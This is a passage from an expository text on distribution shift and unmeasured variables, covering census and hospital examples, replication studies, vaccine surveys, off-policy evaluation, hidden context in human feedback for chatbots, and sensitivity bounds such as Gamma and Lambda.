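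The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. When the covariate part dominates, the models that do best in the source tend to do best in the target. In the six other examples this relation is much weaker, so picking the model with the best source accuracy is unreliable. The relation is weakest for road accidents, where the conditional part is 60%, and fairly strong for taxi trips, where that part is 100%, so it doesn't weaken steadily as the conditional part grows.

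Liu and colleagues also explain why earlier tests may have made the problem look smaller. Several popular benchmarks compare demographic groups within one dataset, such as white men and non-white women. To measure how much a source model loses in these benchmarks, they used the relative regret,

$$
\frac{E_Q[\ell(f_P(X),Y)]}{\min_f E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]} - 1,
$$

where $f_P$ is the best model for the source. This compares the source model with the best one for the target, so it leaves out any loss that comes only from harder cases. For the demographic groups it was small. For most of the shifts in the table above it was much larger, which means that a model trained on the target's own data would have done considerably better.

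The count of 169 pairs shows that when a model fails badly in a new place, a conditional shift is usually the larger part of the reason. But the count covers only large drops, so we can't infer from it that most changes of place cause a large conditional shift.

### Variables that were available all along

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of these conditional shifts, and they tested one candidate. The census records how well a person speaks English, but the income model did not use this variable. Adding it had very different effects in the two places:

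| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without English ability | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English ability | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

The variable improved accuracy by only 0.1 points in California but by 8.3 points in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. An analyst who judged it by its value in California would have discarded it. In the hospital example, living alone likewise matters for only a small group in the source but for most of the target. Recording it would raise the model's accuracy from 79% to 81% at A, where one patient in five lives alone, and from 60.4% to 70% at B, where three in five do.

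The result also changes how we should read the 87% figure. The researchers measured conditional shifts relative to covariates chosen for a prediction benchmark. Some of what looks like the effect of unobserved variables may come from variables that are in the original records but not in the benchmark. An analyst can easily add these from the records, but needs new measurements or further assumptions to handle variables that nobody recorded.

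It is not certain why English ability helped. It may affect earnings in the same way in California and Puerto Rico. But it also comes close to identifying who lives in Puerto Rico, where wages are lower for many reasons. A model that learned in California to predict low incomes for people with little English will predict low incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and will often be right even if language is not the cause. Comparing people in both places who have the same English ability and other covariates could distinguish these explanations. The smaller drop in accuracy is encouraging but weaker evidence, because accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability is on the correct side of one half.

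Liu and colleagues also looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most. They weighted the California and Puerto Rico data to the common distribution, trained a model on each, and fitted a small decision tree to the disagreement between the two models. One tree identified women aged 31 or over with a college education who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law or education. The researchers call this a heuristic case study, but an analyst could start looking for a missing variable in that group.

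### When a network discards the variable

Images differ from tables because people usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains nearly everything that determines the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) examined 7,650 pairs of populations in three tabular datasets and found that conditional shifts were more common in tables, while covariate shifts were more common in images.

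A model can still create a conditional shift by throwing information away. Cai and colleagues studied networks that identify land use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. One network had ordinary training. The other was a domain-adversarial network, one of the methods described earlier that match a representation across populations. The researchers applied the decomposition to each network's representation in place of $X$:

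| Part of the drop (points) | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Source covariates to common | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Conditional part | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Common covariates to target | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

Adversarial training cut the covariate parts from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended. But the conditional part rose by 5.3 points, so the total barely changed, and the adversarial network was no better on the target images. The standard errors on the conditional parts were 0.4 points, far too small to explain that rise. Matching the representation had changed its relation to the outcome.

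The images were the same for both networks, so no missing measurement can explain why only one had a conditional shift.

### Experiments repeated at many sites

Social scientists can test covariate adjustment directly when many laboratories run the same experiment. They adjust one site's result for the recorded characteristics of another site's participants, then compare it with the result the second site obtained.

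Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, studied this question using two large replication projects in psychology. The Pipeline project tested hypotheses about moral judgement, and Many Labs 1 retested 13 earlier findings. Together they provide 680 studies, each testing one of 25 hypotheses at one of 65 sites. The covariates include political ideology, gender, age, education and income.

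For every hypothesis and every pair of sites, the researchers hid the second site's outcomes and predicted its result from the first site's data. They adjusted by doubly robust estimation and by entropy balancing. Because the true effect at a site is unknown, they calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second site's estimate, allowing for sampling noise at both sites. If the covariates captured every relevant difference between the sites, the intervals should have contained the second site's estimate about 95% of the time.

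In both projects, the adjusted intervals contained the second site's result less often than they should have. Intervals that ignored all differences between sites also contained it too rarely, so there were real differences to adjust for. Sometimes the adjusted intervals did worse than the unadjusted ones, which Jin and colleagues explain by saying that the adjustment underestimates the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not necessarily closer to the second site's result either.

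Conditions in these projects should have favoured adjustment. The laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could, and the organisers of the Pipeline project invited laboratories with access to people in whom they expected the original finding to hold. Covariate adjustment also fell short in a third dataset, which covered four hypotheses and 13 deliberately diverse groups of participants.

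*Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and co-authors, 2023), which Jin and colleagues cite, measures more directly how much covariates explain. It compared the effects of welfare-to-work programmes across sites and found that differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in effects. Participants may have differed in other ways, such as motivation, but job markets also differ between places, and local offices may run the same programme differently. Data on individual participants might not show these local differences.

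Kern, Stuart and co-authors (2016) also used data from several sites and, according to Jin and colleagues, found that covariate adjustment was unbiased when averaged over them. That finding is compatible with large errors at individual sites, because those errors can cancel out. If the adjusted forecast is 14 points too low for one hospital and 14 points too high for another, the average error is zero, but neither hospital has a usable forecast. Kern's result therefore offers some reassurance to an organisation that wants the average effect of a programme over many places, but not to an analyst with a single target, whose error does not average out.

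### Why a small shift can leave a large error

Jin and colleagues also found that the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift on a standardised scale. This is more hopeful than their other results and at first seems to contradict them.

To see how this can be, let $m_P(x)$ be the source's average outcome at $x$. The difference between the two populations' averages then has two parts:

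$$
E_Q[Y] - E_P[Y] = \underbrace{E_Q[m_P(X)] - E_P[m_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate part}} + \underbrace{E_Q[Y - m_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional part}} .
$$

This resembles the decomposition of a model's loss, but it compares conditional averages at the target's covariates. Jin and colleagues divide the covariate part by the standard deviation of $m_P(X)$ in the source, and the conditional part by the standard deviation of $Y - m_P(X)$. For a treatment effect, they replace $Y$ with a quantity whose average is the effect.

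| Hospital example | Part of the difference | Standard deviation at A | Standardised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 4.2 points | 7.0 points | 0.60 |
| Conditional | 14.4 points | 40.1 points | 0.36 |

The conditional shift is the smaller one on this scale, but it accounts for more than three quarters of the difference. Age explains very little about which patients return to hospital, so a big change in the age mix moves the readmission rate only slightly. Most of the variation in readmission is among patients of the same age, so a modest conditional shift has a large effect. The same is probably true of many psychology experiments, since Jin and colleagues note that covariates can have low explanatory power in the social sciences. In practice, Jin and colleagues use a more stable measure of the covariate shift, which averages the squared standardised differences over all the covariates.

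In the replication projects, pairs of sites with larger covariate shifts also tended to have larger conditional shifts. Jin and colleagues use this pattern to set the width of their prediction intervals, but they do not expect it to hold everywhere. For example, if researchers recruit participants so that the recorded characteristics match exactly across sites, the covariate shift is zero however much the unrecorded variables differ.

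### Large surveys of vaccination

Surveys provide one of the clearest cases of failed weighting, because official records later gave the right answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and co-authors (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. All three asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The errors are for May 2021:

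| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Small |

The two large surveys are examples of Meng's Big Data Paradox. Using his mathematical identity, the researchers calculated that 250,000 responses could be no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people.

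Delphi–Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education or race, although it asked about both. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high. The bureau invited a random sample of households, but fewer than one in ten responded. The people who answered must therefore have been more likely to be vaccinated than others of the same age, sex, education and race, or more likely to report that they were.

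Axios–Ipsos also weighted by political party, which was closely related to vaccination and which the Census Bureau did not ask about. Its better result could be due to this weighting or to its different recruitment method, which sampled addresses at random and provided internet access to people who lacked it. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, two members of the Delphi team, replied in *Big Data, Big Problems* (2021) that their survey's purpose was to follow changes over time and compare places, and that it did this well. They also objected that Meng's framework attributes all the error to who responds and none to wrong answers. Their first point is reasonable as long as the bias stays about the same across weeks and places, but if it changes, the survey will get trends and comparisons wrong too. Their second point matters for any attempt to blame the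 error on an unobserved variable, since better weights cannot correct a false answer.

### Identifying the cause

Besides unrecorded variables and differences in measurement, Cai and colleagues list changes in people's behaviour as a cause of conditional shifts. Differences in rules can also cause them. American states, for instance, set some of their own eligibility rules for public health insurance, so a person in Louisiana could be insured while a person in Nebraska with the same income, age and family is not. This might account for part of the conditional shift between those states in Liu and colleagues' study, and recording more information about the individuals would not remove that part.

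The replication projects are slightly more informative, because the laboratories used the same materials and measured the same outcomes. This makes a changed rule or measurement less likely, but still possible, and Jin and colleagues mention unintended departures from the protocol. They write that shifts in unobserved variables are common, but their model treats the outcome as a function of the treatment, the covariates and unobserved variables, so anything that changes $Y$ given $X$ counts as such a shift. The term may cover a participant's mood, the weather or the way an assistant read out the instructions.

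Reddy and colleagues make a stronger claim in their subtitle, *Confounding Is to Blame*. A hidden variable that affects both $X$ and $Y$ can change $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$. But finding all four changes in real data does not show that such a variable exists. Suppose hospital B's patients are older than hospital A's, and B also discharges everyone a day earlier, which raises the risk of readmission. All four distributions would differ between the hospitals, even though no hidden variable affects both a patient's age and their risk.

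The best evidence for a missing variable comes from measuring it and adding it to the analysis. If the conditional part then shrinks, as it should have with education in Maryland, that supports the explanation. If not, the analyst can rule out that variable as the main cause and try another, or check whether the two populations define and record the outcome the same way. Among the studies here, only the two census examples included this test, and in one of them the researchers were restoring a variable they had removed themselves.

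These cases are also not a random sample of the occasions on which people apply results from one population to another. Liu and colleagues counted large failures, and the psychology projects had only a handful of demographic covariates. We therefore cannot say what share of real shifts the recorded covariates usually account for. The studies do suggest when to expect large conditional shifts. The shifts were large when the populations were in different places and the data were tables with few covariates, and small when the analyst changed only the age mix within one state. A forecast for a second hospital based on age alone has both features associated with large shifts.

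## Where does the problem arise when AI systems are trained and tested?

Developers of AI systems can face this problem even when they train and use a system in the same place. Much of their data comes from past decision-makers, paid raters or volunteers, who often acted on information that the data omit.

### Learning from logged decisions

A hospital may want to know how well a new treatment rule would work before it lets software apply the rule to patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from a log of past decisions. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability in each context $x$. If the policy $b$ chose the logged actions and $\pi$ is the new policy, the analyst estimates the average reward under $\pi$ by

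$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{b(a_i|x_i)}\,r_i ,
$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that followed decision $i$. This is importance weighting with the action as an extra covariate. A context and action occur together with probability $p(x)\,b(a|x)$ in the log and $p(x)\,\pi(a|x)$ under the new policy, so $p(x)$ cancels from the ratio.

The estimate is right if the average reward for a given context and action does not depend on which policy chose the action. This condition fails when the people who made the logged decisions also used unrecorded information related to the reward. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of bad weather. If the log omits the weather, braking can appear to cause accidents.

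In a constructed example, half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. The doctors can tell which ones, but the log does not record severity.

| Patients | Share | Treated by doctors | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Treatment helps both severe and mild cases. The doctors treat half of all patients, so to evaluate a policy of treating everyone, the analyst gives each treated patient a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$ and each untreated patient a weight of zero. But 80% of the treated patients are severely ill, so the recovery rate among all treated patients is $0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 58\%$. The untreated patients are mostly mild cases, and the recovery rate among all untreated patients is 70%.

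| Policy | Estimate from the weighted log | Actual recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 58% | 70% |
| Doctors' current practice | 64% | 64% |
| Treat no one | 70% | 55% |

Estimates from the log rank the policies in the wrong order. A hospital that followed them would stop treating patients, expecting the recovery rate to rise by 6 percentage points, but it would fall by 9. The estimate for current practice is exactly right, so checking the method against the hospital's present recovery rate would not reveal the error.

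Severe illness lowers a treated patient's chance of recovery by 40 percentage points, and it is 30 percentage points more common among the log's treated patients than among all patients. By the earlier error formula, the estimate for treating everyone is therefore $40 \times 0.3 = 12$ percentage points too low.

### Hormone therapy and search advertising

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a case in which an observational study of past treatment choices and a randomized trial disagreed. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ran both to test whether hormone replacement therapy prevents chronic disease. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was dangerously more common among the women who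 received it.

Many researchers attribute the discrepancy to exercise, diet and other healthy habits, which were more common among women who chose the therapy. This may not be the whole explanation, since the trial included few younger women, for whom the therapy may be less risky.

Kallus and Zhou used both datasets to test methods that learn a treatment policy, training on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluating the policies on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied. For moderate bonuses, policies from ordinary weighting did worse than treating nobody. Kallus and Zhou's own method selects the policy with the best worst-case improvement over treating nobody, given an assumed limit on the hidden influence. For some values of that limit, its policies did better than treating nobody. But when the bonus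 was large, ordinary weighting did better, because their method's cautious policies withheld a treatment that was good for almost everyone.

Commercial logs have the same weakness. Kallus and Zhou cite research at eBay, where a randomized trial showed that search advertising was less effective than the search records had suggested. The records did not show which users already intended to buy.

### When the system records its own probabilities

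The analyst may be able to avoid the problem if software made the logged decisions, because a policy that used only the recorded context satisfies the condition by design. But Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that even automated policies at technology companies often depend on features that nobody logs.

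As in survey sampling, the analyst does not need those features if the system logged its probability of choosing each action. Suppose software had made the hospital's decisions and recorded a probability of 0.8 for each treated severe patient and 0.2 for each treated mild patient. Weighting by one over this probability gives these patients weights of 1.25 and 5, respectively. The estimate for treating everyone becomes $0.4 \times 1.25 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 90\% = 70\%$, which is correct even though the log does not record severity.

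Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for treatment effects in *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding*, with online advertising in mind. An advertiser chooses which users to target, but the bidding platform's algorithms determine who sees the advert, using information that the advertiser cannot observe. If the platform disclosed the true probability of each user seeing the advert, the advertiser could estimate the advert's effect without bias. Overlap would still be necessary, because the advertiser would have no evidence about the effect on kinds of user who are never shown the advert.

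Advertisers usually have only probabilities estimated from the features they can see, so Zhang and colleagues propose training against the worst case within a range around those estimates. In their own tests with unobserved confounding, this did 5.4% better than ordinary weighting. Analysts of medical records are in a similar position, because doctors do not record how likely they were to treat each patient.

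### Many decisions in a row

Treating a patient or steering a robot takes a sequence of decisions. The analyst then multiplies the weights for all $T$ decisions and estimates the new policy's average outcome by

$$
E_b\!\left[\,Y\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{b(a_t|h_t)}\right],
$$

where $h_t$ is the recorded history up to decision $t$. A small hidden influence on each decision can add up to a large bias.

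Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect. Suppose that half of all patients will recover whatever happens. The doctor knows which patients these are and prescribes a useless pill at 60% of their visits and at 40% of the other patients' visits. Among patients who received the pill at all $T$ visits, the odds of recovery are $1.5^T$ to one.

| Number of visits | Estimate for always prescribing | Estimate for never prescribing | Actual rate for both |
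|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

After ten visits, the useless pill looks like a near-certain cure. The estimates are also very noisy, because only about 3 patients in 1,000 receive the pill at all ten visits.

Researchers have therefore tried to calculate a range for the new policy's value instead of a single figure. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, do this for processes that continue indefinitely. They assume that the hidden factor has a limited influence on each decision and that earlier decisions do not affect the factor. They warn that without the second assumption, an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative" as decisions accumulate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that when hidden factors influence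 every decision, the bounds become uninformative after more than a handful of periods.

Namkoong and colleagues get more useful bounds by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An emergency doctor told them that unrecorded factors often influence the first decision about antibiotics. An undiagnosed heart condition, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that after this first decision, the medical team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

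In one simulation, the hidden factor changed the odds of giving antibiotics at the start by a factor of five. The bounds could still show that starting with antibiotics was better, as long as the analyst assumed a factor below 5.6. A simpler bound could no longer show this at 1.75. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumption that the hidden factor affects only one decision, but in a real hospital an undiagnosed heart condition could easily affect later decisions.

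Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, limit how long the hidden factor lasts, but not how strong it is. A new factor may affect each treatment decision and the patient's next recorded state, but must have no direct effect after that. A brief flare-up of symptoms meets this condition, while chronic frailty or poverty does not. Under this assumption, they calculate the narrowest possible bounds.

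Such bounds can be very wide. In the treatment example, which involves a single decision, the log records how the treated half of the patients fared, but the other half could have had any recovery rate from 0% to 100% if treated. The overall recovery rate would therefore be between 29% and 79% if everyone were treated, and between 35% and 85% if no one were. Each range contains the true rate for its policy, but the ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better.

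### Taking a policy to a new population

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy entirely from past data, without trying it out. A developer who then uses the policy in a new population may face two separate problems, even if both come from the same unrecorded variable.

Suppose a second hospital has 70% severe patients, and each group responds to treatment as before. Treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 62%, and treating no one would give 45%.

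| Evidence from the first hospital | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log | 58% | 70% |
| Randomized trial | 70% | 55% |
| Actual rates at the second hospital | 62% | 45% |

A trial removes the doctors' influence on who gets treated, so it ranks the policies correctly. But its estimates are still 8 and 10 points too high for the second hospital, because the patients there are more severely ill. Treatment helps both mild and severe cases in this example. If it harmed mild cases, the different mix of patients could also change which policy is best.

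Liao and colleagues address both problems by combining several sources, each of which shares a different part of its workings with the target. Suppose a blood test $W$, which treatment does not affect, is on record at two hospitals. One has the target's recovery rates for patients with a given test result and treatment, and the other has the target's distribution of test results. Ignoring hidden confounding for the moment, the target's average outcome for context $x$ and treatment $a$ is then

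$$
E^{(2)}\bigl[\,E^{(1)}[Y \mid x, a, W]\;\big|\;x\,\bigr],
$$

where the superscripts indicate which hospital supplies each average. If the test identified severe patients exactly, the analyst could combine the four recovery rates from one hospital with the 70% share of severe patients from the other, which gives the correct 62% and 45%.

When hidden factors also influenced the logged treatments, Liao and colleagues add variables, including instruments, which influence the treatment but affect recovery only through it. Their method then chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest across all models that fit the data reasonably well. This caution protects against small samples and poor coverage of the relevant actions, but not against a mistake about which parts the sources share with the target. The analyst has to know from elsewhere which parts are shared.

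### Feedback from human judges

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Judges compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict which response the judges will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the responses but usually no information about the judge.

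*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's input. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and have little interest in the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but leaves poorer students without information they need.

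Suppose 20% of the judges have low incomes and prefer an answer about the grant, while the other 80% prefer a different answer. The company then offers the chatbot to schools where 60% of students have low incomes. These students ask about costs more often, so the company gives more weight to comparisons on prompts about costs. But all comparisons on the same prompt get the same weight, so the grant answer still wins only 20% of them, even though 60% of the new users would prefer it.

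If the developer had recorded the judges' incomes, weighting low-income judges by 3 and the others by 0.5 would give the right figure. Income would also matter less if the prompts revealed it.

We cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether a change of judges matters. A 20–80 split could also arise if every judge, rich or poor, had a 20% chance of choosing the grant answer, in which case a new pool would split the same way. With one anonymous comparison per judge, the data would be identical under both explanations. Recording who made each judgement and asking the same people more than once would help to distinguish them.

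Hidden context can also cause trouble when the judges and users are the same people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard training method ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. For a set $\mathcal A$ of possible responses, this is

$$
BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b),
$$

or the average share of comparisons that response $a$ wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any score to any response. The Borda count ignores how much each judge cares. If the grant answer is worth 10 points to a low-income student and costs a high-income student 1 point, its average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, yet it loses 80% of its comparisons. Better weights for the mix of judges would not solve this, because the comparisons do not record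 the size of each benefit.

The judges' instructions can also be hidden context. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons in which judges looked for helpful responses with others in which they looked for harmless ones. A reward model trained on both is not given the instruction behind each comparison, so changing the proportions of the two would change its scores, even for the same prompts and responses. This omission is easier to fix than most, because whoever combines the two sets can label each comparison with its source.

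Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context may matter. When they applied this to the Anthropic data and penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model became much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The developer of the college chatbot could tell from a wide range that students might disagree about the grant, but not how many of the new users want to hear about it.

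### When participants choose the test cases

People can also distort an evaluation by deciding which cases to submit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this problem in its second experiment on whether AI tools help experienced programmers (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

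In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures an unreliable guide to AI's real effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Other developers declined to join, partly because they did not want to give up AI for half their work and probably also because METR had cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour.

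Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but METR wanted to know about the developers' work in general. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on tasks held back, and the held-back tasks would take up a fifth of all working time without AI. The overall saving is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$, but the experiment includes only submitted tasks, so its result is 10%. Weighting the submitted tasks by length or project would not correct this if the held-back tasks benefit more from AI than submitted tasks of the same length in the same project.

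METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the time saved. The survey does not show by how much, because it counts the developers who held back tasks, not the tasks. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks are affected, which would limit the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, uses deliberately high values to explore the possible effects of selection. It arrives at a 20% speedup, which it does not present as a best guess.

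After the random assignment, developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. These problems could bias the results even for the submitted tasks.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to join and submit all their tasks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers holding any back, but the results would then apply to tasks the researchers had chosen. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would reduce the selection of tasks but make it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI. Some developers also said that they now take on different kinds of work because AI is good at it,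 so a list of the tasks they would do without AI no longer represents the work they do with it.

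## What can be concluded if the variable stays unmeasured?

An analyst who cannot find out who lives alone can still calculate a range for Hospital B's readmission rate. The width depends on how much the analyst allows the two hospitals to differ. B has supplied no outcomes, so without any assumption about them the range runs from 0% to 100%. The economist Charles Manski made worst-case bounds of this kind a standard tool. They are more useful when the analyst knows some of the outcomes, as with the treatment log in the previous section.

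### Limiting the conditional shift

To narrow the range, the analyst can limit how far the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ at B may depart from the one at A:

$$
\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)} \;\le\; \Gamma \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y .
$$

The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$. Setting it to 1 gives covariate shift. With $\Gamma = 1.2$, each outcome must be between $1/1.2$ and 1.2 times as common among B's patients as among A's patients of the same age.

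Let $p$ be A's readmission rate in one age group and $q$ the rate at B. The limit applies to patients who return and to those who don't, so $q$ lies between $p/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma p$, and $1-q$ lies between $(1-p)/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma(1-p)$. Together these give

$$
\max\!\left\{\frac{p}{\Gamma},\; 1-\Gamma(1-p)\right\} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min\!\left\{\Gamma p,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Gamma}\right\}.
$$

With A's rates of 14% and 28%, the first term in each bracket is binding until $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.6, so up to that point the analyst can just multiply or divide A's rates by $\Gamma$. For $\Gamma = 1.2$, the highest possible rates are 16.8% and 33.6%, which average $0.2 \times 16.8\% + 0.8 \times 33.6\% = 30.2\%$ over B's ages.

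| $\Gamma$ | Lowest rate at B | Highest rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 1.2 | 21.0% | 30.2% |
| 1.39 | 18.1% | 35.0% |
| 1.6 | 15.8% | 40.3% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 69.2% |

B's actual rate of 39.6% is outside the range for $\Gamma = 1.2$ and just inside the range for $\Gamma = 1.6$. B's rates of 22% and 44% are both 1.57 times A's, so the limit holds for any $\Gamma$ of at least 1.57.

These calculations treat A's rates as exact. With 1,000 patients, the analyst should add a margin for sampling error at each end of the range in the table. More patients would shrink that margin but not the range itself.

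The analyst can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose B has enough beds for a readmission rate of up to 35%. The smallest $\Gamma$ that allows this rate is $35/25.2$, or about 1.39. The hospital's managers can then consider whether patients at B might be 39% more likely to return than patients of the same age at A. They cannot determine this from the data, but people who know both districts may have a view.

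### Limiting the weights

An older limit, the marginal sensitivity model, comes from research on treatment effects. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, attribute it to Tan (2006). It limits how much knowing $U$ could change the odds that a person received the treatment:

$$
\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)/[1-e(x,u)]}{e(x)/[1-e(x)]} \;\le\; \Lambda ,
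$$

where $e(x)$ is the probability of treatment given the covariates and $e(x,u)$ is the probability given $U$ as well.

For the two hospitals, we can replace "received the treatment" with "comes from B". The odds of coming from B are proportional to the importance weights, so the limit becomes $1/\Lambda \le w^*(x,u)/w(x) \le \Lambda$. Older patients have an age weight of 1.6 and full weights of 0.8 and 4.8, which are 0.5 and 3 times the age weight. The ratios are the same for younger patients, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 3, although a $\Gamma$ of 1.57 is enough.

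The two numbers differ because living alone is three times as common at B but only partly determines who is readmitted. The marginal sensitivity model allows for an unobserved variable that completely determines who is readmitted, so $\Lambda = 3$ gives the same range as $\Gamma = 3$, from 8.4% to 69.2%. An analyst can judge how much more common living alone might be at B more easily than how much readmission might differ at each age, but a limit based on the first judgment gives a much wider range than living alone could produce.

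This approach is more successful with the treatment log. The odds of treatment were 4 for severe patients, $1/4$ for mild ones and 1 overall, so the true $\Lambda$ is 4. With $\Lambda$ limited to 4, the recovery rate is between 36% and 74% if everyone is treated and between 44% and 81% if no one is. These ranges are only slightly narrower than the worst-case ones, 29% to 79% and 35% to 85%. However, $\Lambda$ needs to be only 1.4 before both policies could have the same recovery rate, 64%. The conclusion from the log that treatment does harm therefore depends on doctors having used very little unrecorded information. A hospital that knew how its doctors chose whom to treat would have had good reason to distrust that conclusion.

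Dorn and Guo found that an influential earlier method gave unnecessarily wide ranges for this model because it varied each person's weight within the limit without checking that the weighted covariates still matched the target's. In the hospital example with a limit of 1.2, that method would find the highest readmission rate by multiplying the weight of every readmitted patient by 1.2, dividing all other weights by 1.2 and rescaling. The result would be 32.7% instead of 30.2%. But with these weights, 80.9% of patients would be 65 or over, and the analyst knows that the share at B is 80%.

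The difference can be much larger. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, everyone has a 50% chance of treatment, and the outcome is a normally distributed covariate plus standard normal noise. With $\Lambda = 2$, the average outcome under treatment must lie within 0.27 of zero. If the covariate has a standard deviation of 3, the earlier method's interval extends at least 0.85 on either side of zero.

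Dorn and Guo prove that one constraint is enough for each bound, although matching the whole distribution of the covariates seems to require infinitely many. For the upper bound, the weights must balance the outcome's quantile at level $\Lambda/(\Lambda+1)$ given the covariates. If the analyst estimates this quantile badly, the range becomes too wide rather than too narrow. Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, so they do not cover readmission.

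### Two quantities instead of one

$\Gamma$ and $\Lambda$ must hold for every kind of case, so one unusual group can force the analyst to choose a large value. A different approach limits the variance of the weights. Hartman and Huang, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, rewrite the covariance formula for the error so that only two quantities in it are unknown. In the present notation,

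$$
E_Q[Y] - E_P[wY] = \rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{var}_P(Y)\;\mathrm{var}_P(w)\;\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{var}_P(w^*-w)}{\mathrm{var}_P(w^*)} .
$$

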